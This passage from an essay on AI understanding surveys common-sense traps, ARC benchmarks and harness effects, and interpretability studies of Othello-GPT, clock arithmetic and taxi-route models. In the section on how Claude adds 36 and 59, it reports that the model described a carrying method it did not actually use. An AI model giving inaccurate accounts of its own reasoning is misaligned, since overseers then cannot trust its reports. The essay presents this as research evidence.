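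In early 2026, a question about washing a car became a popular way to get chatbots to answer wrongly. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested a version in which the user wants to wash a car, says the car wash is 100 metres away, and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. *BrainBench* reports that the company Opper AI gave 53 models a version of the question and most of them recommended walking.

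Jo's experiment is evidence against the obvious diagnosis that the models lack a piece of common sense. Given only the question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered "drive" in 20 attempts. When Jo instructed it to describe the situation and state the task before answering, it chose "drive" 17 times. The instructions contained no information about cars, so the model must already have had what it needed. Giving it details about the user, including where the car was parked, produced only 6 right answers out of 20.

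The improvement was fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 when given the same kind of instructions. When those instructions were part of a long prompt like those companies use in their products, it answered correctly between 0% and 30% of the time.

The wording may be partly to blame. People rarely ask a question with such an obvious answer, so a cooperative listener might look for a more sensible one and assume, say, that the car is already at the car wash. But a model that had assumed this would probably mention it. In one reply reproduced in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), the chatbot says that the only reason to drive would be trouble with walking. It apparently took the question to be about getting a person, not a car, to the car wash.

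Wu and colleagues wrote 1,145 questions with a similar trap, in which a request full of numbers depends on something impossible. Someone might want to carry water in a slotted spoon, or to buy umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. A model passed if it pointed out the problem and didn't go along with the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of twelve models, with 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 27.7%, and the weakest model, MiniMax-M2.7, got 8.8%. These scores are weak evidence of how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept rewriting the questions until a strong model failed them.

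In some cases a model identified the problem and helped with the plan anyway. Wu and colleagues took these cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact directly, without the request. More than 90% of the answers were correct. They conclude that the models have the common sense but fail to apply it. This is convincing for the cases they retested, but in those the model had already identified the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 never mentioned the problem in 31% of all the questions, and the experiment doesn't show whether it had the relevant knowledge there. When Wu and colleagues told two models to check first whether a request was feasible, their scores rose considerably, which suggests that in many of these cases too, the models had the knowledge and failed to apply it.

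People also read carelessly, as the question about Moses and the ark shows, so judging AI systems fairly requires human scores on the same questions. Where researchers have measured human performance, people get about 4% of the *IntPhys 2* videos wrong, 6% of WinoGrande, 8% of Winograd's sentences and 26% of Physion. Sonnet 4.5 answered "walk" to the car wash question all 20 times it was asked. A distracted person might well give the same answer, but would probably notice the mistake on rereading the question.

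By McCarthy's definition, a model that needs a reminder to answer correctly lacks common sense, or at least doesn't have it reliably, because his program had to draw the obvious consequences *for itself*. In his notation, the car wash question requires a model to replace want(at(I, car wash)) with want(at(car, car wash)), and nobody who asks the question will mention that step. A person who needed a reminder to bring the car would know how car washes work, but her friends would still say that she had no common sense.

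## Abstraction and analogy

Anyone who has used a car wash knows that the car has to be there. Mitchell thinks that understanding also means adapting such knowledge to cases that look different. Suppose a hotel receptionist hands a plastic card to a guest who has only ever used metal keys. The card has no teeth and doesn't turn in a lock, but she can still work out that it is the key to her room, because she knows that keys let the right people through locked doors.

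On Mitchell's view, a person who couldn't recognize a hotel key card as a key wouldn't really have the concept of a key. A concept that covered only familiar examples would be little more than a list, which would be out of date once hotels changed their locks. A hotel guest needs abstraction to form the general idea of a key, and analogy to see that the card does the same job as a metal key at home.

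### Letter strings

In 1985 Douglas Hofstadter proposed studying analogy-making with puzzles that use only letters, such as "If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?"

Most people answer ijl. They notice that the last letter changed to the next one in the alphabet, and they do the same to ijk. Other rules fit the example equally well. "Change the last letter to d" gives ijd, and "change every c to d" leaves ijk as it is. But ijl seems better because it depends on the roles of the letters, "last" and "next", which carry over easily to other strings.

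The solver has to adapt the rule for some strings, such as xyz, because no letter comes after z. The solver could go back to the start of the alphabet and answer xya. Another answer is wyz, which treats xyz as a mirror image of abc, so that "last" becomes "first" and "next" becomes "previous". As Hofstadter's doctoral student in the 1980s, Mitchell worked on Copycat, a program that made changes of this kind.

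A permuted alphabet helps show whether a solver is following the rule or repeating a familiar sequence. Suppose l and m swap places, so that the alphabet runs i, j, k, m, l, n. Changing abc to abd still moves the last letter forward by one, but the letter after k is now m, so ijk should change to ijm. A solver who ignores the new order and relies on the ordinary alphabet will write ijl.

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave a new set of letter-string problems to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 did better overall than the students. It also did well, though unevenly, on problems that required applying a change shown in letters to real-world concepts.

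Two other groups then altered the problems. Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) reports that GPT-3 had little success with larger steps through the alphabet or with a made-up alphabet, while people still did well. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested both GPT-3 and GPT-4 and found that neither model reliably solved variations that people handled well. They kept the original definition of a correct answer, which Webb and colleagues had based on their own intuitions about which answers showed abstract reasoning.

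Webb and colleagues replied that a made-up alphabet also tests counting, because the solver has to find each letter's place in an unfamiliar list, and LLMs of the time were bad at counting. They reported that GPT-4 could solve the altered problems when allowed to write and run code.

This is a reasonable reply, since a model could see that the last letter has to move on by one and then lose its place in the permuted alphabet. But the people in these experiments managed without a computer. The wrong answers would be more informative than the scores. A model that keeps writing ijl is following the ordinary alphabet, whereas one that writes ijn may have the right idea but have miscounted. The results are also old, and because GPT-3 and the GPT-4 of the time weren't reasoning models, their scores are a poor guide to how current models would handle a permuted alphabet.

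### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence. Developers can produce almost any level of skill by supplying enough training data or by building in what they know about the task. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In a simplified form, his formula is:

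intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Priors are what the system has before it starts learning, and experience is what it encounters while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond that experience. If one chess player reaches a given level after 500 games and another reaches it after five million, they are equally skilled, but the first has learned far more efficiently. Chollet's full formula measures these quantities by the lengths of the shortest computer programs for certain tasks. No general method can calculate those lengths, so the formula can guide test design but can't produce a score directly.

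The definition fits Mitchell's argument well because it excludes performance that comes from having covered every case in advance. Under this definition, a chess program can be superhuman at chess without being very intelligent.

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to put the definition into practice. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. In one puzzle, the first grid has crooked green lines on a black background. In the second, any black cells completely enclosed by the lines turn yellow, and all other cells stay the same. Solving it requires the idea of being inside something, but no knowledge gained from reading.

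Chollet deliberately limited the puzzles to notions close to the core knowledge that some psychologists attribute to infants, such as objects, number and simple geometry. If everyone starts with roughly the same priors and sees only a few examples, differences in score should mostly reflect how well they generalise.

### From 3% to 92.5%

In 2024 a competition offered $600,000 for a program that solved more than 85% of a hidden set of ARC puzzles, and the best entry reached about 54%. At the end of the year, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 solved 76% of a different set at low effort and 88% at high effort. People averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set.

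On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026.

One reason for the progress was a method that *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls a refinement loop. For each puzzle, a system proposes a rule, often as a short program, then repeatedly checks the result and revises the rule. People also test their guesses against the examples. But the method needs examples with known answers, which a doctor with a puzzling patient usually doesn't have.

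*ARC Prize 2025* also describes competitive results from networks with only seven million weights and no training on general text. GPT-3 has 25,000 times as many weights. A network that small can't have much general knowledge, so a good ARC score on its own is hard to treat as a sign of general intelligence, though it could still be a sign of skill at abstracting rules from grids.

### Two scores for the same model

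ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static grids with simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, find out what the controls do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The best model scored 0.5% at release. The Decoder reported that ARC-AGI-3's creators saw such scores as a sign of how far AI was from humanlike adaptability.

Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, used the same hidden games both times. In these tests, the harness is the software that sends the model each screen as text, passes the model's move to the game, and determines how much the model can remember between moves.

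The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it requires a model to select what to carry forward in visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how the test harness can affect a model's score. In July, the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra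 show an effect in the same direction.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", well above its best score in the Standard harness. TNW also corrects a popular comparison, which it had published itself, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement in a few months.

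The Standard figure is better for comparing models because they all play under the same conditions. I think the adapter figure is a better guide to whether Astra can learn the games. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also play badly, and we would blame her memory before doubting her grasp of the rules. But ARC Prize thinks a future human-level system should manage with the Standard harness.

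Both figures measure the number of actions Astra took against a human baseline, not just the share of games it finished. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. In the adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines.

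By Chollet's definition, this looks like a very good result. But his formula divides by priors as well as experience, and the action count leaves out everything Astra learned in training. ARC's designers try to deal with this by making the games unfamiliar and using only core knowledge, but developers can still train models on the 25 public games or on imitations of them. That practice would give a model a head start, though it would still have to discover the rules of each hidden game.

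Astra's notes are better evidence of understanding than its score. ARC Prize found that Astra recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which actions had to come next, in a compact notation it made up as it played. In a separate setup that let it run code, Astra wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then added rules for combat and moving patrols. It also compared its predictions with what happened in the game. These rules are close to the causal knowledge that Mitchell and Krakauer require of a concept, since Astra could use them to work out the effect of a move before making it.

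Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that the model builds explicit models of the games, an approach he has recommended for years. He adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize also says it isn't claiming Astra has human-level general intelligence. Its games have fixed rules and clear goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, but none of this is guaranteed in a real-world situation such as when a hotel guest's card doesn't work.

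OpenAI has since released a newer model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports gains in November on office, legal and coding tasks, but these tests of professional work give little evidence of how the model would learn an unfamiliar game.

### Right answers from unintended rules

A solver can get an ARC puzzle right by using a rule its designer never thought of, just as BERT could choose the right warrant by looking for "not". *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev and colleagues, 2023) groups simple puzzles around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", to make such shortcuts harder. A solver that has the concept should be able to use it in every puzzle in a group, even though the puzzles look different. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reports an early test in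 which GPT-4 was far behind people, and a version given the puzzles as images did substantially worse than the text version.

Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Mitchell, went further in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) by asking models to state their rule as well as produce the grid. They tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 480 test grids, first as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour, and then as images. They sorted the stated rules by whether they captured the intended idea, fit the examples in some unintended way, or failed to fit them.

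In one puzzle, the correct rule is to remove the highest and lowest objects in the grid, and Claude produced this rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit representing their colour, and remove the first two. This happened to fit every example but gave the wrong answer for the test grid. In another puzzle, where the answer is the colour in the middle, Claude's rule was to find the digits that appeared least often and take the second smallest, which gave the right answer.

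The table gives the results when the models could also run code. The last column combines the published percentages for right and wrong grids.

| Solver and format | Right grids | Right grids with an unintended or wrong rule | All grids with the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 27% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 28% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 19% | 57% |
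| o3, images | 29.2% | 30% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 21% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 39% | 14% |
| People, images | 73% | 7% | at least 54% |

The third column gives a share of the correct grids only. The Claude and Gemini figures for images are based on about 30 correct grids each, so they are very uncertain.

When the puzzles were presented as text, o3 slightly outscored people, but for more than a quarter of its correct answers, the rule it gave did not capture the concept behind the puzzle. On this evidence, its score overstated its grasp of the concepts. When the puzzles were presented as images, the models often misjudged the size of the grid, and all three stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct answer, so their scores understated their grasp of the concepts. This fits the suspicion that some failures on visual tests come from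 misperceiving the image.

Beger and colleagues accept that unintended rules aren't incorrect, only different from the ones people were meant to find. Anyone given a grid of digits may reasonably look for patterns in the digits, and the researchers didn't test people on the text version. But their percentages imply that o3's grid was right about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule for a text puzzle, and only about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the examples. Mitchell would predict this, since a rule that fits the examples by coincidence is less likely to carry over to a new case.

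The comparison with people is less certain. The original experimenters didn't collect rules from people who got the grid wrong, and for about 19% of right answers the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. People may therefore have found the intended rule far more often than o3, or only about as often. The rule a model stated may also differ from the one it used, although rule and grid agreed in more than 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked. When they ran a smaller set of the text puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. The models seem to have found the intended concept on some attempts and missed it on others.

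### Changing the symbols

Beger and colleagues also ran a small experiment, similar to the one with the permuted alphabet, on a newer model, GPT-5.2. They replaced each digit in the ARC grids with a symbol, so that 0 became an exclamation mark and 1 a question mark, and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. Averaged over two runs, the model's score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

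They suspect that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model to the digits. Alternatively, rows of punctuation may be harder for an LLM to read, because it divides text into chunks and may divide these rows awkwardly. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would help separate the two explanations, since the grids would stay as easy to read. Either way, the model kept most of its ability on the older puzzles after the change. GPT-5.2 depended much less on the familiar digits than GPT-3 seemed to depend on the familiar alphabet.

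In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids, so that models were less likely to be familiar with them. They tested only models whose weights are public, which excludes Astra and its rivals. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It scored 83% on puzzles about the centre of something but only 33% on counting puzzles.

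Every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If a model got every grid right when it had a puzzle's rule and every grid wrong when it didn't, a score of 63.5% of grids would mean that it solved about 63.5% of the puzzles completely. If it had an independent 63.5% chance of getting each grid right, it would solve only about 1% completely. The best result lies between these two figures, so the model probably had a reliable rule for some puzzles and a partial or unreliable one for many others.

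### Mitchell's view in 2026

Mitchell has not accepted high ARC scores as evidence of humanlike abstraction. She, Beger and colleagues argue that accuracy alone can't show which concepts a model used. In March 2026 she told Riley that dealing with novelty requires something like a world model, an internal representation of how part of the world works, and that analogy is "very much part of that". She didn't think LLMs had that kind of capacity yet. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) described her view that AI is an "alien intelligence" and that researchers should study it with methods psychologists developed for babies and animals.

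Both interviews came before Astra's results, which are the best evidence so far against her March remark. Astra wrote down the rules of games it hadn't played before and used them to plan. She could reply that Astra may have learned to handle one style of game, and that its rules might fail if the games looked different. Researchers could test this by applying the idea behind ConceptARC. They would take a mechanism Astra had mastered, such as a door that opens only while something rests on a switch, and build new games where it looks completely different. A player that has the concept should need fewer moves with each new game.

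## What has been found inside the models

GPT-6 Astra's notes on the ARC games were good evidence because anyone could read them. But most of a network's work leaves only long lists of unlabelled numbers, so even the people who built it can't look up what it has learned.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, have both argued that a network can't become very good at predicting text without understanding it. Sutskever's example is a detective novel. On the last page, the detective gathers the suspects and announces the murderer's name. To predict that name, a reader has to have followed the clues. The argument goes roughly like this:

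1. What people write depends on what they are writing about, such as who had a key to the library.
2. So a good enough predictor of text must model the things the text is about.
3. LLMs are very good at predicting text.
4. So LLMs model the things the text is about.

This argument makes it plausible that LLMs model some of the world, but it doesn't show how much, because very good prediction may not require as full a model as perfect prediction would. A perfect predictor would name the murderer in a novel that nobody had read before. Most of a real LLM's score comes from easier words, and it could guess many murderers because crime writers seldom pick the obvious suspect. Researchers can investigate by looking inside the models, because a rule and a store of memorised cases can give the same answers but need different computations.

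### Reading a board from a network

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tried this with Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs to their own colour, and every move must flip at least one disc.

Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C4 or H6, and the task was to predict the next move. The training data contained no rules, no pictures of the board and no mention of colours. After training, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. They then trained another copy, leaving out every game that began with one particular move of the four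 possible opening moves. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time, so it can't have relied on memorised games.

To find out what it relied on instead, they used probes. As the model processes a game, each of its layers produces 512 numbers, called activations. A probe is a separate small program that learns to predict something from those numbers, such as whether square E6 is empty, black or white. If it succeeds on new games, the activations contain that information. The best probe misclassified only 1.7% of squares, while probes of an untrained network misclassified about a quarter.

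This probe was a small neural network, though, and *Agentic Large Language Models* cautions that the probe, rather than the model, might have computed the state of the board. A linear probe, which can only multiply the activations by fixed numbers and add them up, is too simple to do that. But the linear probes that Li and colleagues tried were wrong about more than 20% of squares.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that Othello-GPT sorts discs by whether they belong to the player about to move or to the opponent. The earlier probes had tested for black and white, which was the wrong distinction. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly. Storing the board this way is sensible because the rule for legal moves is then the same for both players.

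Even a high probe score needs to be compared with a baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) calculated how well a program could do if it knew who had placed each disc but never worked out any flips. The program got 80% of squares right by colour, more than a linear probe of Othello-GPT did, so the linear probe's score for black and white is no evidence that the model tracks the board. For "mine" and "yours", the program got 81% and the linear probe 99%, which is good evidence that the model works out the flips.

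### Changing the board

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether Othello-GPT used its internal board, Li and colleagues left the list of moves unchanged but adjusted the activations halfway through the computation until the probe decoded a different colour for one square. If the model used the board to choose moves, it should then predict moves that were legal on the edited board.

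After the edit, the model's predictions closely matched the edited board. Li and colleagues counted an error for every legal move the model missed and every illegal move it predicted. Across 1,000 cases, the original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when judged against the edited board, and the predictions after the edit averaged 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, the edits produced boards that no legal game could reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The training data can't have included those positions, so the model was applying something general to them.

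Nanda and colleagues got the same effect more simply, by adding a fixed list of numbers, the direction for "mine" or "yours", to each layer's activations. They could also remove a disc from the internal board by adding the direction for "empty".

The internal board doesn't explain everything the model does. In the second half of a game, Othello-GPT often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it also uses shortcuts late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. But editing the internal board still changed its late moves as expected, with 0.112 errors on average. The model seems to combine a rule based on the board with shortcuts that usually give the same result.

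### Adding on a circle

On a clock, 9 + 5 = 2, because five hours after nine is two. In 2023 Nanda and a different group of colleagues studied a small network that had learned to add this way on a clock with 113 hours. They had trained it on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorised those pairs and got almost all the others wrong. After thousands more rounds of training, it quite suddenly began to get the others right too. Researchers call this "grokking", and Beckmann and Queloz recount that someone discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before a holiday.

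The network had learned to place the numbers on a circle. If *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, and the network represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle. It can then add two angles by multiplying:

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

On an ordinary clock, *w* is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The formula gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of both 60° (the position of 2) and 300° (the position of 10). A similar formula for the sine gives 0.87, which fits 2 but not 10.

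The network then gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is highest when *c* is correct. With 113 numbers on one circle, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, which is too close to be reliable. The network therefore uses five circles, on which the numbers advance by different angles, and adds up the scores. A wrong answer may come close to the top score on one circle, but not on all five. Performance collapsed when the researchers removed these five components from the network's output, and improved slightly when they removed everything else.

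The network's score on its training pairs was perfect before and after the change, so that score couldn't show whether it had memorised a table or learned a rule. Tests on new pairs showed that it had learned something general, but researchers had to examine the weights to find out what. Beckmann and Queloz add that networks typically become simpler when they grok, meaning that a shorter description is enough to specify them. This fits Mitchell and Krakauer's view that understanding involves compression, although the network adds using cosines, unlike children at school.

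### Maps of places

Othello and clock arithmetic are much simpler than the subjects LLMs write about. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for maps in Llama-2, Meta's family of LLMs. Their linear probes could estimate a place's latitude and longitude from the activations its name produced. Other probes could estimate dates, such as when a historical figure died. The results extended earlier findings about colours and directions to thousands of real places and events.

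The spelling of a place name reveals a lot about where the place is. A county ending in "-shire", for example, is probably British. Garg measured how much by training programs to predict locations from short runs of letters in the names. Their scores are given as *R*², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average location. Using spelling alone, the programs scored 0.61 for places around the world and 0.46 for places in the United States. The published probes of Llama-2 closed between 63% and 77% of the remaining gap to a perfect score, so the model had learned geography that the spelling doesn't reveal.

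Within New York City, however, spelling alone scored 0.33 and the probe of the largest Llama-2 scored 0.36, a difference within the margin of error. The apparent map of the city may therefore have come from borough names and street numbers in the text.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested whether a model needs an accurate map of a city to give good directions. They trained language models on taxi rides in Manhattan, representing each ride as a starting point, a destination and the turns between them, such as north or south-east. A model trained on the shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips, and nearly all of its individual turns were legal.

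Making legal moves is weak evidence that a model has an internal map of the board. "Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" shows this with a variant of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns, and any column that isn't full is a legal choice. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal choice in more than 99% of positions.

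Vafa and colleagues therefore used a stricter test. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, a model with a correct map should accept the same continuations after both, because the same ones are legal. Such a model would score 1. The model trained on the shortest routes scored 0.10, and one trained on random wandering scored 0.50. The researchers also reconstructed the street map that best fitted the second model's routes. It included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

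The shortest-route model often failed after detours that a taxi driver who knew the streets would work around. When experimenters replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced 10%, the share fell to 6%.

Othello-GPT did well on the same tests, but only the version trained on random games. The version that Li and colleagues trained on about 112,000 championship games did badly. Strong players avoid most legal positions, and the championship set was much smaller than the random one, so training on it was less likely to teach the model the full rules. GPT-4 did badly on a version of the test with seating puzzles. It solved every puzzle whose clues left only one possible arrangement, but it often treated two sets of clues differently when they left the same arrangements open.

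### A good map and a lost driver

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the wandering model's activations and reached a different conclusion about its map. For 99.6% of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could tell from the activations at least 90% of the time. When they edited the model's internal representation of the taxi's location to place it next to its destination, the model usually made the right turn for the new location.

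Researchers found a separate mechanism for choosing among legal turns, which they call a goal compass because it encodes the direction of the destination. When they disabled this mechanism, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

Most of the model's mistakes came from failures to track the taxi's location. The model stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns in its activations, which is called superposition. On long, unusual routes, the pattern for the current intersection weakened, and the pattern for a wrong one could dominate. The model then made a turn that was legal at the wrong intersection. Vafa and colleagues had reconstructed their map from the model's routes, so these errors appeared on it as streets that don't exist.

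To test this explanation, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the pattern for the correct intersection after every turn. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate on the hardest detours rose from 63% to 72%. The map was therefore usable, although researchers had to supply the taxi's true position and the model still failed on more than a quarter of the hardest detours.

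The shortest-route model was the best at giving efficient directions, but Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections from its activations, and it never completed the hardest detour test. Vafa and colleagues were right that a model can give excellent directions with a very poor map, but wrong to infer from the wandering model's bad routes that its map was poor. Training matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a model trained to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. The map reconstructed from its routes was closer to the real streets.

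### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

In 2025 Vafa and another group of colleagues trained a model on the orbits of planets, and it predicted their positions very accurately. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, and searched for a formula that matched its answers. They found a different wrong formula for each sample of solar systems, rather than Newton's law.

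*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of this to how the model received its data. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own code, which started out random. The model therefore had to learn which intervals were next to each other, and it did so poorly. Without a good estimate of distance, it couldn't work out a force that depends on distance.

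Liu and colleagues gave their own networks exact coordinates and varied how many past positions the networks could use. With 100 positions, probes could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse with an *R*² of 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. With two positions, probes read the force better than the ellipse, with an *R*² of 0.999 for the force. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they give the planet's location and speed. A network with a long record can instead fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve, as Kepler would have done.

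The ellipse-fitting networks also made better predictions, because a long record averages out small errors. Anyone choosing between the networks by score would therefore have picked one that encoded the force less well. Liu and colleagues suspect that a force-based network would perform better in situations unlike its training data, but they didn't test this. They also probed the activations without editing them, so it isn't certain that the two-position networks used the force they encoded.

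### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model from the preeclampsia experiment, adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum. Another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

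The model probably learned to explain addition from people's descriptions of how they do it, and to add from a different kind of evidence. People also give false accounts of their own thinking, but someone who adds 36 and 60 and then subtracts 1 can usually say so. The mismatch counts against trusting the model's explanations, though it isn't evidence that the model can't add. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's proposal to reduce testing works only if a system uses the method it states.

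### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to argue against the view that LLMs only match surface patterns. They start from the idea that understanding means grasping how things are connected, and they distinguish three tiers by what a model connects:

- Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. It depends on features, which are directions in a model's activations that stand for something. Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to descriptions in several languages and to photographs.
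- State-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts, for example that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes. Othello-GPT's board is a small example.
- Principled understanding replaces a collection of memorised facts with a compact mechanism that connects them, as the clock-arithmetic network did.

Beckmann and Queloz count a feature as a concept only if it responds to the right things and also affects what the model does. The bridge feature met the second condition. When the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero were also directions of this kind.

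The tiers describe individual mechanisms rather than whole models. Beckmann and Queloz stress that one model can have a principled mechanism for some tasks and rely on crude word statistics for others, and can use several mechanisms at once for a single task. This seems to describe Othello-GPT's late moves, or Claude's two paths to 95, better than a verdict that the model does or doesn't understand. Finding one impressive circuit therefore reveals little about the rest of the model.

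### Whether structure is enough

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes from the probes and edits that Othello-GPT has a systematic understanding of the game. This overstates its understanding of the game, though not of the board. Othello-GPT learned from random legal moves, so nothing in its training depended on winning. A person who could list every legal move but didn't know that players try to finish with the most discs wouldn't understand Othello, and Ulam would have said that she didn't know what the discs were for.

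A pocket calculator has a compact mechanism for addition that covers every case it can display, but few people think it understands addition. One possible difference is that engineers designed the calculator's circuit, whereas the clock-arithmetic network's mechanism developed in training. But if someone copied the network's weights by hand into a new machine, the copy would add in the same way without any training. Anyone who credits the network with understanding but not the calculator has to explain why a mechanism's history matters, or accept that understanding requires more than the mechanism, such as connections to counting, money and other uses of addition.

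The findings still weaken one important objection to treating high scores as evidence of understanding, which is that a system could give the right answers without any model of what they are about, as Block's look-up table does. The experiments that edited Othello-GPT's internal board show that it isn't such a table. A doctor who learned that a chatbot's answers came from an internal causal model of the kidney should raise her odds that it understands kidney disease by more than she would after another exam pass. Someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness could accept all these results without changing their odds.

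The taxi model may be the most useful warning for the doctor. A chatbot could have a good internal model of how erythropoietin affects the blood and still give dangerous advice late in a long conversation because it had lost track of which patient the doctor was asking about.

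## Proposals to learn from human cognition

During training, Othello-GPT developed an internal board and a small network developed a way to add by placing numbers on a circle, though nobody designed either mechanism. Mitchell wanted AI researchers to return to studying human cognition. Her advice combines two proposals, to build machines on principles taken from human minds and to test machines with the methods psychologists use on infants and animals. A developer could accept either proposal without the other, and the main objection to the first doesn't apply to the second.

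### From Turing's child machine to learned world models

In his 1950 paper, Turing suggested that programmers simulate a child's mind and then educate it, instead of writing an adult mind directly. He guessed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He expected to try out many child machines, keep those that learned well, and teach them partly by reward and punishment. He left open how much to build into the machine at the start.

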